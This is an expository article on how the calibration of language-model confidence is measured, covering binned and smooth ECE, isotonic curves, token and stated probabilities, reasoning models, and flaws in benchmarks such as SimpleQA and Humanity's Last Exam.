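Wide bins conceal real errors when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer answers, so chance variation creates apparent errors. When ECE rises with the number of bins, the increase may come from real errors that wider bins hid, from chance variation, or from both.

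### Equal-count bins and corrected estimates

Lane's review lists 82 calibration metrics, many of them attempts to fix ECE. One of the simplest puts the same number of answers in each bin. With equal-width bins, most of a confident model's answers land in the top few bins, and the two lowest bins were empty for one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested. Equal-count bins avoid this, and Lane reports evidence that they reduce the bias. For the 20 answers, four bins of five give an ECE of 0.105. But where answers are sparse, a bin has to cover a wide range of confidences, so more errors can cancel inside it.

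Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from meteorology that removes the bias directly. It applies to the squared error. From each bin's squared gap it subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{accuracy}_b\,(1-\text{accuracy}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right].$$

For ten answers at a confidence of 0.5, chance produces an average squared gap of 0.025, and the subtracted term also averages 0.025. The 20 answers in the table have an uncorrected squared error of 0.025 and a corrected one of −0.036. A true squared error can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that these answers give no evidence of miscalibration.

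The corrected estimate also needs less data. In Kumar and colleagues' proven guarantees, using 100 times as many bins requires about 100 times as many answers with the usual estimate, but only about ten times as many with the corrected one. They confirmed the advantage on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly drawing small samples from 7,000 images and comparing each estimate with the error on the whole set. For ordinary ECE, they offer only a rule of thumb that worked well in experiments but has no proof. The correction also doesn't reveal errors that cancel inside a bin. To address this, they restrict the model's output to a limited set of confidence values, so that no bin mixes different ones.

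### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.7, they average the outcomes of all answers, giving more weight to those with confidences closer to 0.7. The weights follow a bell curve, so a small change in an answer's confidence changes the result only slightly. Their smooth ECE averages the absolute values of the smoothed differences between outcomes and confidences.

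The width of the bell curve has the same role as the width of a bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width at which the error equals the width itself, and that value is the smooth ECE. There is exactly one such width because widening the curve never increases the error. For the model that gives 0.51 to right answers and 0.49 to wrong ones, the smooth ECE is about 0.06, compared with a binned ECE of 0.49.

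Smooth ECE provably lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is how far the confidences would have to move, on average, for the model to be perfectly calibrated. It can therefore separate well-calibrated models from badly calibrated ones. But the range is wide (0.005 to 0.2 when $d$ is 0.01), so a small difference between two models may not show which is better calibrated.

Smoothing, like binning, lets opposite errors at neighbouring confidences cancel. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues that any method using bins or smoothing must give up either statistical certainty or fine detail. It recommends sorting the answers by confidence and plotting the running total of outcome minus confidence. A calibrated model gives a nearly flat line, and a downward slope marks a region of overconfidence. The plot needs no bins, but readers have to judge slopes instead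 of comparing points with a diagonal.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, calculated both measures for six language models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the confidences that DeepSeek-R1 stated had an ECE of 0.067 and a smooth ECE of 0.061. For GPT-4o, asked to reason before stating its confidence, the figures were 0.310 and 0.157. GPT-4o's figures need some caution. Smooth ECE, as Błasiok and Nakkiran define it, can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy, so if GPT-4o was overconfident at every level, the two measures should have been about equal. Either it was underconfident at some levels and overconfident at others nearby, or the software treated confidences near 100% differently.

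The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. Abbasli and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o's token probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a simple correction curve using separate data. The adjusted probabilities had a lower ECE than the stated confidences (0.232 against 0.310) but a higher smooth ECE (0.225 against 0.157).

### Monotonic curves and uncertainty bands

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins, on the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their method, isotonic regression, starts with one group for each distinct confidence. Whenever a group has a lower accuracy than the group below it, the procedure merges the two, and it continues until no such pair remains. In the example, the model was right at 0.35 and wrong at 0.45, so those two answers merge into a group with an accuracy of 0.5. The final result for all 20 answers is:

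| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30–0.70 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.75–0.85 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 5 | 0.80 |

This method has no settings to adjust, so everyone who applies it to the same data gets the same diagram. For the Niamey forecasts, the spike disappeared. But the method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If a model really is less accurate at 0.9 than at 0.8, the method flattens the dip, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that recalibration by isotonic regression is then less than optimal. The first row of the table suggests that the method can also fit noise, because a single wrong answer sets the accuracy at 0.25 to zero.

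Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram. To draw a consistency band, they assume that the model is perfectly calibrated, simulate new outcomes from its confidences many times, and mark the region around the diagonal that contains 90% of the resulting curves at each confidence. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. In the top bin of the original table, six of eight answers were right at an average confidence of 0.9. A perfectly calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time, so the shortfall could be due to chance. A confidence band instead surrounds the estimated curve and indicates where the true one may lie.

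In simulations, the 90% bands were generally accurate or slightly too wide. Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. Benchmark questions often violate that assumption, for example when ten of them are about the same passage, and the bands are then likely to be too narrow.

Bootstrap intervals, a more general tool, estimate how much ECE might vary with a different sample of questions. A researcher draws a new set of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates ECE, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times to see how widely the results spread. This does not remove the upward bias, because each new set retains the chance gaps of the original and adds more. The interval for a perfectly calibrated model can therefore lie entirely above zero. A better test for miscalibration is to simulate outcomes from the model's own confidences,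 as with the consistency band, and check whether the observed ECE is unusually high by comparison.

### Round-number confidences

Researchers designed most of these repairs for classifiers whose confidences can take any value. When a language model writes out its confidence, it tends to choose from a few round numbers, mostly high ones. Suppose a model states its confidence in 200 answers as follows:

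| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |

With ten equal-width bins, at least seven are empty, and ECE depends on which bin includes a confidence that falls on an edge, a detail papers rarely mention. If the lower bin includes it, as in the definition of Guo and colleagues, the 90% and 95% answers are in separate bins and ECE is 0.12. If the upper bin includes it, they share a bin, their calibration errors partly cancel, and ECE is 0.09. Equal-count bins are no better, because four bins of 50 would have to split the answers with 95% confidence arbitrarily.

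The natural solution is to give each stated value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for forecasts with a small set of possible values, such as the Finnish rain forecasts they examined, which were all multiples of 10%. Different confidences then never share a bin, so the bin edges no longer matter.

Sampling error remains, and it varies greatly between the stated confidence values. At 95%, accuracy is 15 points too low, more than seven times the typical chance error of 2 points for 120 answers, so the model is clearly overconfident there. At 80%, the 10-point shortfall could be chance, because it is not much larger than the typical error of 7 points for 30 answers. The apparent underconfidence at 90% could also be chance. The model never stated a confidence below 80%, so these 200 answers provide no evidence about its calibration at lower values such as 40%.

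## Which number counts as the model's probability

Every calibration measure starts from a confidence for each answer, but a language model has no single number that serves as its confidence. Researchers obtain one in four main ways:

- The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- The draw frequency is the share of replies that give the answer when someone sends the same request many times.
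- P(True) is the token probability of "True" when someone shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.
- The stated probability is the number the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model which city was the seat of Australia's government in 1920. The right answer is Melbourne, because parliament did not move to Canberra until 1927. In this invented example, the reply starts with "Melbourne" with probability 0.55, "Canberra" with 0.25, "The" with 0.12 and "Sydney" with 0.08. Replies that start with "The" are full sentences, and three-quarters of them name Melbourne.

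The token probability of the one-word answer is 0.55. The draw frequency approaches 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.64 because it also counts full sentences that name Melbourne. Adding up the token probabilities of every reply that names Melbourne would give 0.64 too. Both methods therefore use the same distribution, and their results differ here only because 0.55 covers a single wording.

P(True) and the stated probability come from new requests, so the model computes new distributions, which may not match the original one. Suppose that after the proposed answer "Melbourne" the model gives 0.63 to "True", 0.27 to "False" and the rest to other tokens. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False", which gives 0.70. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "True" directly, 0.63.

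When someone asks a model for its confidence, it might write "90%". That number is sampled from a distribution over numbers, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, read from the model at the point where it writes its confidence. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to "90", 0.2 to "95" and 0.3 to "60", a single reply may be as high as 95% or as low as 60%, and the average is 82%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes calculating a continuous confidence from the digit probabilities in this way.

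So the same model has a confidence in Melbourne of 0.55, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.82 or 0.90, depending on the method.

Sampling settings change the draw frequency further. At a temperature of 0.5, Melbourne would appear in about 82% of replies instead of 64%, and at a temperature near zero it would appear in all of them. Many interfaces also offer a setting called top-p, which keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a chosen total probability. With top-p at 0.7, only "Melbourne" and "Canberra" would remain as possible first tokens, and Melbourne's share would be 0.55/0.80, or 69%.

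### Length, wording and context

The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so extra words lower it. If the model gives "Melbourne" 0.55 but writes "Melbourne, Victoria", with 0.1 for the comma and 0.9 for "Victoria", the product falls to 0.05, although the longer answer is just as correct. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.37 here. This removes the penalty for length, but the result is not the probability of any event, so there is little reason to expect it to match accuracy.

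The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model gave a guess and a stated probability in one reply. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the grading fixed, and calculated the guess's geometric mean after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question, and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It averaged 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess, and was above accuracy in all 20.

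The change also altered how the answers ranked by confidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of the stated probabilities stayed at 0.702. Stated probabilities would therefore appear to separate the answers better if a researcher used the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. Such a reversal was statistically clear in 8 of the 20 combinations. The shift also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters.

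Telling the model to give a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed most of the gap. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in full sentences, so the one-word reply "Melbourne" is improbable however well the model has learned the fact. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and recommend using the prompt that the model will actually be given.

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems because each option has a one-letter label. A common shortcut is to treat the most probable letter at the start of the reply as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked this shortcut against the written replies of six chat models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.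 The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by the letter and 41.0% when scored by the written answer. For Mixtral, a stronger model from Mistral, the letter and the written answer differed on 9.0% of questions.

Some replies began with a phrase such as "Sure", and others refused to answer. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9, the answer letters have a combined probability of at most 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 produces a distribution over replies that the model seldom gives. The prompt could also distort the letters' probabilities. When it contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model on opinion questions, while the written answers were more evenly spread. These models are now old, and the mismatch was already much smaller in the stronger ones. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), still found written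 answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except for a model whose first tokens already matched its written answers.

### Asking whether an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the P(True) method. They mainly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. With that option present, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is correct rather than only compare them.

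The models answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics and programming, then judged whether the answers were true or false. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigned to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, which suggests that a model's own plausible mistakes are particularly hard for it to detect.

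Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled answers. After training only on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, improved its LAMBADA Brier score to 0.108.

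Such a predictor might learn which questions are difficult for any model, without learning anything about its own model's knowledge. One test of this compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own performance slightly better than the other's.

### Asking for a number

The best-known comparison of stated probabilities with other methods is by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT:

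| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw frequency of the most common answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Frequency of "True" for a proposed answer | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability, in the same reply as the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probability, in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated probabilities for four guesses, in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

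Asking for the probability in the same reply worked better than asking afterwards, and asking for four guesses helped most on the science questions and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of several guesses to a psychology finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Tian and colleagues describe their baseline as the model's conditional probability, but they estimated it from ten draws because many providers did not reveal token probabilities. With only ten draws, the typical chance error is 15 percentage points if the true frequency is 64%. They tried 20 draws with GPT-3.5 and found no meaningful improvement in calibration. For Anthropic's Claude models, they used the default top-p of 0.7, which truncates the distribution and exaggerates the probability of likely answers.

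Stated probabilities also had a clearer advantage in calibration than in overall quality. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, using the stated probability cut the calibration error from 0.078 to 0.024. But after Tian and colleagues corrected both kinds of confidence with a single fitted parameter, the stated probability had a slightly worse Brier score (0.084 against 0.077). On the science questions, the corrected stated probability had the better score (0.165 against 0.186). The methods could also select different answers to the same question, so part of each difference may come from differences in accuracy. Kim and Kang avoid this problem by scoring the same fixed answer with every method.

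Stated probabilities also depend on wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the request, for example by asking for a number from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100% or from 0 to 10, and found that larger models gave more stable confidences. Kim and Kang varied the answer instead. Models stated a probability 0.114 higher when given a correct trivia answer in the dataset's main spelling than when given another accepted spelling. The difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was about half that, at 0.056.

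Training can greatly improve stated probabilities. Li and colleagues trained models to minimize the expected Brier score of the number they write. This score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. Across five sets of questions, the training reduced the average calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.277 to 0.108.

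### Reasoning before the answer

Most leading models now write a long reasoning text before they answer, which changes what the token probability of the answer means. If $x$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $r$ a reasoning text, the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose 65% of a model's reasoning texts about the Australian question end with Melbourne as the answer, and the other 35% end with Canberra. After reasoning, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the city it concluded with and 0.01 to the other. The overall probability of Melbourne is then 0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 0.65. But a researcher who reads the token probability after a single run will see 0.99 for one of the two cities, and can't tell from that figure that another run might end differently.

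The sum covers too many possible texts to calculate, so a researcher has to estimate it by running the model repeatedly. Reducing the typical error to 2 percentage points would take about 570 runs for this one question. Averaging the final token probabilities instead of counting the answers would reduce the variance by only about 4%, because nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed an extreme version of this effect in a model that answers questions about images. The model reasoned and answered, then repeated the process with its earlier reasoning and answer still in its context. The token probability of its answer rose from clearly below 1 to almost 1 after one repetition. In a separate test, the final answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when the answer was wrong.

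Users sometimes need a probability other than the overall one. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right. If one run finds a valid proof that most runs miss, low confidence beforehand and high confidence afterwards can both be correct. The 0.99 in the Australian example, by contrast, mostly reflects that the answer follows from the text above it, and it would be just as high after a mistaken argument.

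Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses three estimates, based on the model's internal activity, on token probabilities throughout the reasoning, and on whether repeated samples of a reasoning step agree in meaning. Stated probabilities are still easy to obtain, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that the calibration of reasoning models' stated probabilities did not, on average, depend on the prompting strategy.

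### What providers reveal

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities at every step, but the providers of the leading commercial models decide whether users can see them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot request token probabilities or set temperature or top-p when reasoning is on. As of October 2026, they could turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) reports the same restriction for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose token probabilities were available only with reasoning off. A test of those probabilities therefore measures the model in a mode that many people never use.

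Developers can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to omit temperature and top-p. Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's reply, which rules out Kim and Kang's technique of starting the reply with a chosen answer and having the model write only the probability. Researchers can still count draws and ask for stated probabilities from models like these, but they can't check how either changes with temperature.

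### The dispute over belief

Some researchers treat these numbers as different measurements of the same thing. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* assumes that two of its methods measure the same underlying belief, so their scores should be highly correlated. Kadavath and colleagues say that if a model's P(True) judgements are more accurate than chance, and especially if they are calibrated, then P(True) indicates whether the model believes an answer.

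In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) of Google DeepMind challenges the idea that stated confidence measures the chance of being right at all. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict these decisions about as well as it predicted correctness.

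Across four models without reasoning and two multiple-choice tests, confidence stated on a ten-step scale predicted the decisions better, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.13. The median advantage for token probabilities was 0.02. In reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the decisions better in 15 of 16 cases.

The ordinary interpretation could also explain this gap. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence level, its confidence would determine the decision exactly but predict correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In Gemma 4, an open Google model, the internal activity just after an answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94,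 but correctness with only 0.66.

These results are good evidence that stated confidence contains more than a noisy estimate of correctness, but they don't rule out that it is a belief. Many philosophers connect the strength of a belief with readiness to act on it. By that standard, a number that predicts whether the model will stand by its answer is a strong candidate for the strength of its belief, even if the belief is poorly informed. The result also depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness. That was plausible for the models without reasoning, but in reasoning models stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven cases.

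Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. A belief about a historical fact should not depend on how someone else spells the answer, but the stated probabilities in Kim and Kang's study did. The token scores in their study also changed greatly with the prompt, even for identical answers. Draw frequencies have a different problem, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks any number in that range at random, it will be right about three-quarters of the time because that is how common composite numbers are, whether or not it has learned what "composite" means.

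## Why question-and-answer benchmarks hide miscalibration

An ordinary benchmark can check a model's confidence only on average, however researchers measure that confidence, because each answer is either right or wrong. The average confidence can match the share of correct answers even when the confidence is wrong for every individual question.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 75% confidence, and gets 95% of one half right and 55% of the other. Its ECE is zero, whatever bins the researcher uses, because its 20-point underconfidence on the first half cancels its 20-point overconfidence on the second.

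The Brier score does not reveal the fault either. The model scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the same as if it had a 75% chance of being right on every question. Stating 95% confidence on the half it answers with 95% accuracy, and 55% on the other half, would have lowered the score to (0.0475 + 0.2475)/2 = 0.1475. But a reader who sees only 0.1875 cannot tell that a better score was possible.

Checking each half separately reveals the problem if the researcher knows where to divide the questions. Suppose the model does well on famous people and badly on obscure ones, but the researcher sorts the questions into science and history. If 60% of the science questions and 40% of the history questions concern famous people, accuracy is 79% in science and 71% in history, and the 20-point calibration errors look like 4-point errors. If both subjects have the same share of famous people, the errors don't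 show up at all.

Dividing the questions into groups in many different ways helps only up to a point. Twenty yes/no labels define more than a million combinations, so with 1,000 questions, nearly all of the combinations would be empty. Broader groups contain enough questions to test, but some will appear miscalibrated by chance. In a group of 50 questions with a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 6 percentage points. Among 100 such groups, around five would seem miscalibrated by 12 points or more even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

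ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose their groups in advance. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each kind: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on the "unknowable" ones, so an overall average would understate its errors.

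The unknowable questions were meant to set the correct probability in advance. With four options, 25% looks like the correct confidence, and the better models usually gave it. But they were right much more than 25% of the time, probably because some options were more plausible than others; a kiosk, for example, is more likely to be green than pink.

### What current benchmarks measure

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested calibration in two ways on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. They also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Every model they asked for a percentage overstated its confidence, but the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched accuracy for OpenAI's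 o1-preview.

Models are still overconfident on such questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's and found that models from several families consistently stated high confidence in wrong answers. When models wrote that they did not know, their stated confidence was almost always near zero. These replies can distort the calibration score. If a model declines half the questions and a researcher counts each refusal as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the refusals are perfectly calibrated, so they halve the model's ECE without improving the answers it does give.

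In the procedure of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a model also writes an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the score is the root-mean-square calibration error, here in percentage points. When the benchmark first appeared, models combined accuracies below 10% with errors above 80. By autumn 2026 the top three entries on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard were:

| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if the model always claimed 100% |
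|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error of a model that is always certain. That error falls as accuracy rises, so part of the improvement since 2025 is automatic. The leader's error is only a little below that of an always-certain model. The second model has much better confidence estimates, but the leaderboard ranks by accuracy.

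The way these benchmarks select questions also makes models look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that several leading models got wrong, and SimpleQA kept only questions for which at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence should get 800 right. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 it missed, the model will be 80% confident and wrong on every question. The effect is weaker for newer models, but it remains to the extent that they repeat the older models' mistakes.

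*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by when a player chooses to answer. It contains 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues that starts hard and gets easier. In live matches, a team could interrupt at any point but lost points for a wrong answer. Seventeen teams of experienced players competed, sometimes against GPT-4, GPT-4o or a small Mistral model. The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. One question about the writer Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Zora Neale Hurston's home town. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly named Walker.

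The comparison favours people in two ways. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses while writing, and their instructions encouraged clues that led it to confident mistakes. The researchers also used earlier games with ordinary questions to set the confidence level at which each model interrupted. That level could be too low for harder questions, causing a model to interrupt too early. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how current systems would perform.

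A separate problem is that GRACE's own metric, CalScore, is not a proper scoring rule. At each clue it adds the model's confidence if the guess is right and subtracts it if the guess is wrong, with more weight on clues that come before most human teams have answered. Before weighting, a model that has probability $p$ of being right and reports confidence $c$ has an expected score of $(2p-1)c$. If $p$ is 0.7, the model maximizes its expected score by claiming 100% confidence, as it would under absolute error.

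ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, which avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses at 25% confidence. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but a single person is a weak human baseline.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong if its answer key is faulty. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, examined the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. In one case, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will match the key on only about 87% of them, and will look overconfident by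 about 3 points.

The problem is much larger in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. One faulty question asked how often a model would accept tokens proposed by an identical copy of itself. The answer key gave "less than 1" because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations, but the theoretical rate is exactly 1.

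They then compared models' calibration errors before and after the corrections, using text-only questions:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Corrected questions only, original | Corrected questions only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 74 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

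On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Many of its apparent confident errors had been right answers. But the corrections removed only 7 to 10 points of calibration error across the whole set, so wrong answer keys explain a minority of the measured overconfidence. They may explain slightly less than the table suggests, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions. Experts made the final decisions, but this could still have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

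### Grading written answers

Most factual benchmarks now use another language model to decide whether a written answer matches the key. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. But even a few grading errors can distort the small group of answers marked wrong. In their check of 1,000 human answers, the grader marked 56 as incorrect, and 15 of those were correct. Those 15 made up 1.5% of all the answers and 27% of the ones marked incorrect.

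Calibration is harder to measure for longer answers, because an answer such as a biography can contain many claims, some right and some wrong. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A stated confidence of 95% would then be calibrated for each claim but 35 percentage points too high for the whole answer. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) found that models such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 seemed well calibrated when judged on whole responses but did much worse on individual facts.

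A benchmark also needs a rule for handling refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the questions it refused went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A reliability diagram based on the first method would mix the two models' confidences. ConfidenceBench instead replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, so a model cannot improve its score by declining difficult questions.

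### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer. In one common language task, people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Benchmarks usually treat the majority's choice as correct. If 60 of 100 people choose "neither", a model that predicts the vote exactly gives that answer a probability of 0.6, but is scored as 40 points underconfident.

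In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) measured calibration on about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 human votes each. A predictor that reproduced the vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the adjustment, RoBERTa matched the votes almost perfectly on fewer pairs than before.

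The pairs came from cases where earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of votes on each question, a form of distributional calibration. This requires many votes per question, which few datasets provide.

### Leaked answers and future events

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. Its high confidence in those answers is then justified, but doesn't show how well calibrated it is on new questions. Suppose a model recalls 400 of 1,000 answers with complete confidence, and on the other 600 it states 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Its ECE on the benchmark is 0.12. On new questions like those 600, it would be 0.20.

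On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI notes a suspicion that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the test, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Private questions are a partial defence against this. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set to check for overfitting, but Scale Labs does not report any model's results on it.

Questions about future events are safer, since nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecast, but it is hard to collect enough results. Checking whether 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time takes 100 such forecasts for a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the model gives that probability to one question in ten, 1,000 questions have to resolve. Many of them may depend on the same election or war, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would. By the time questions about next year resolve, the developer may have replaced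 the model. Asking about past events gives immediate results, but the answers may again be in the training data.

### Too few mistakes

As models improve, they make fewer errors on benchmarks, which leaves fewer to study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. A model with 98% accuracy makes ten mistakes on a 500-question benchmark.

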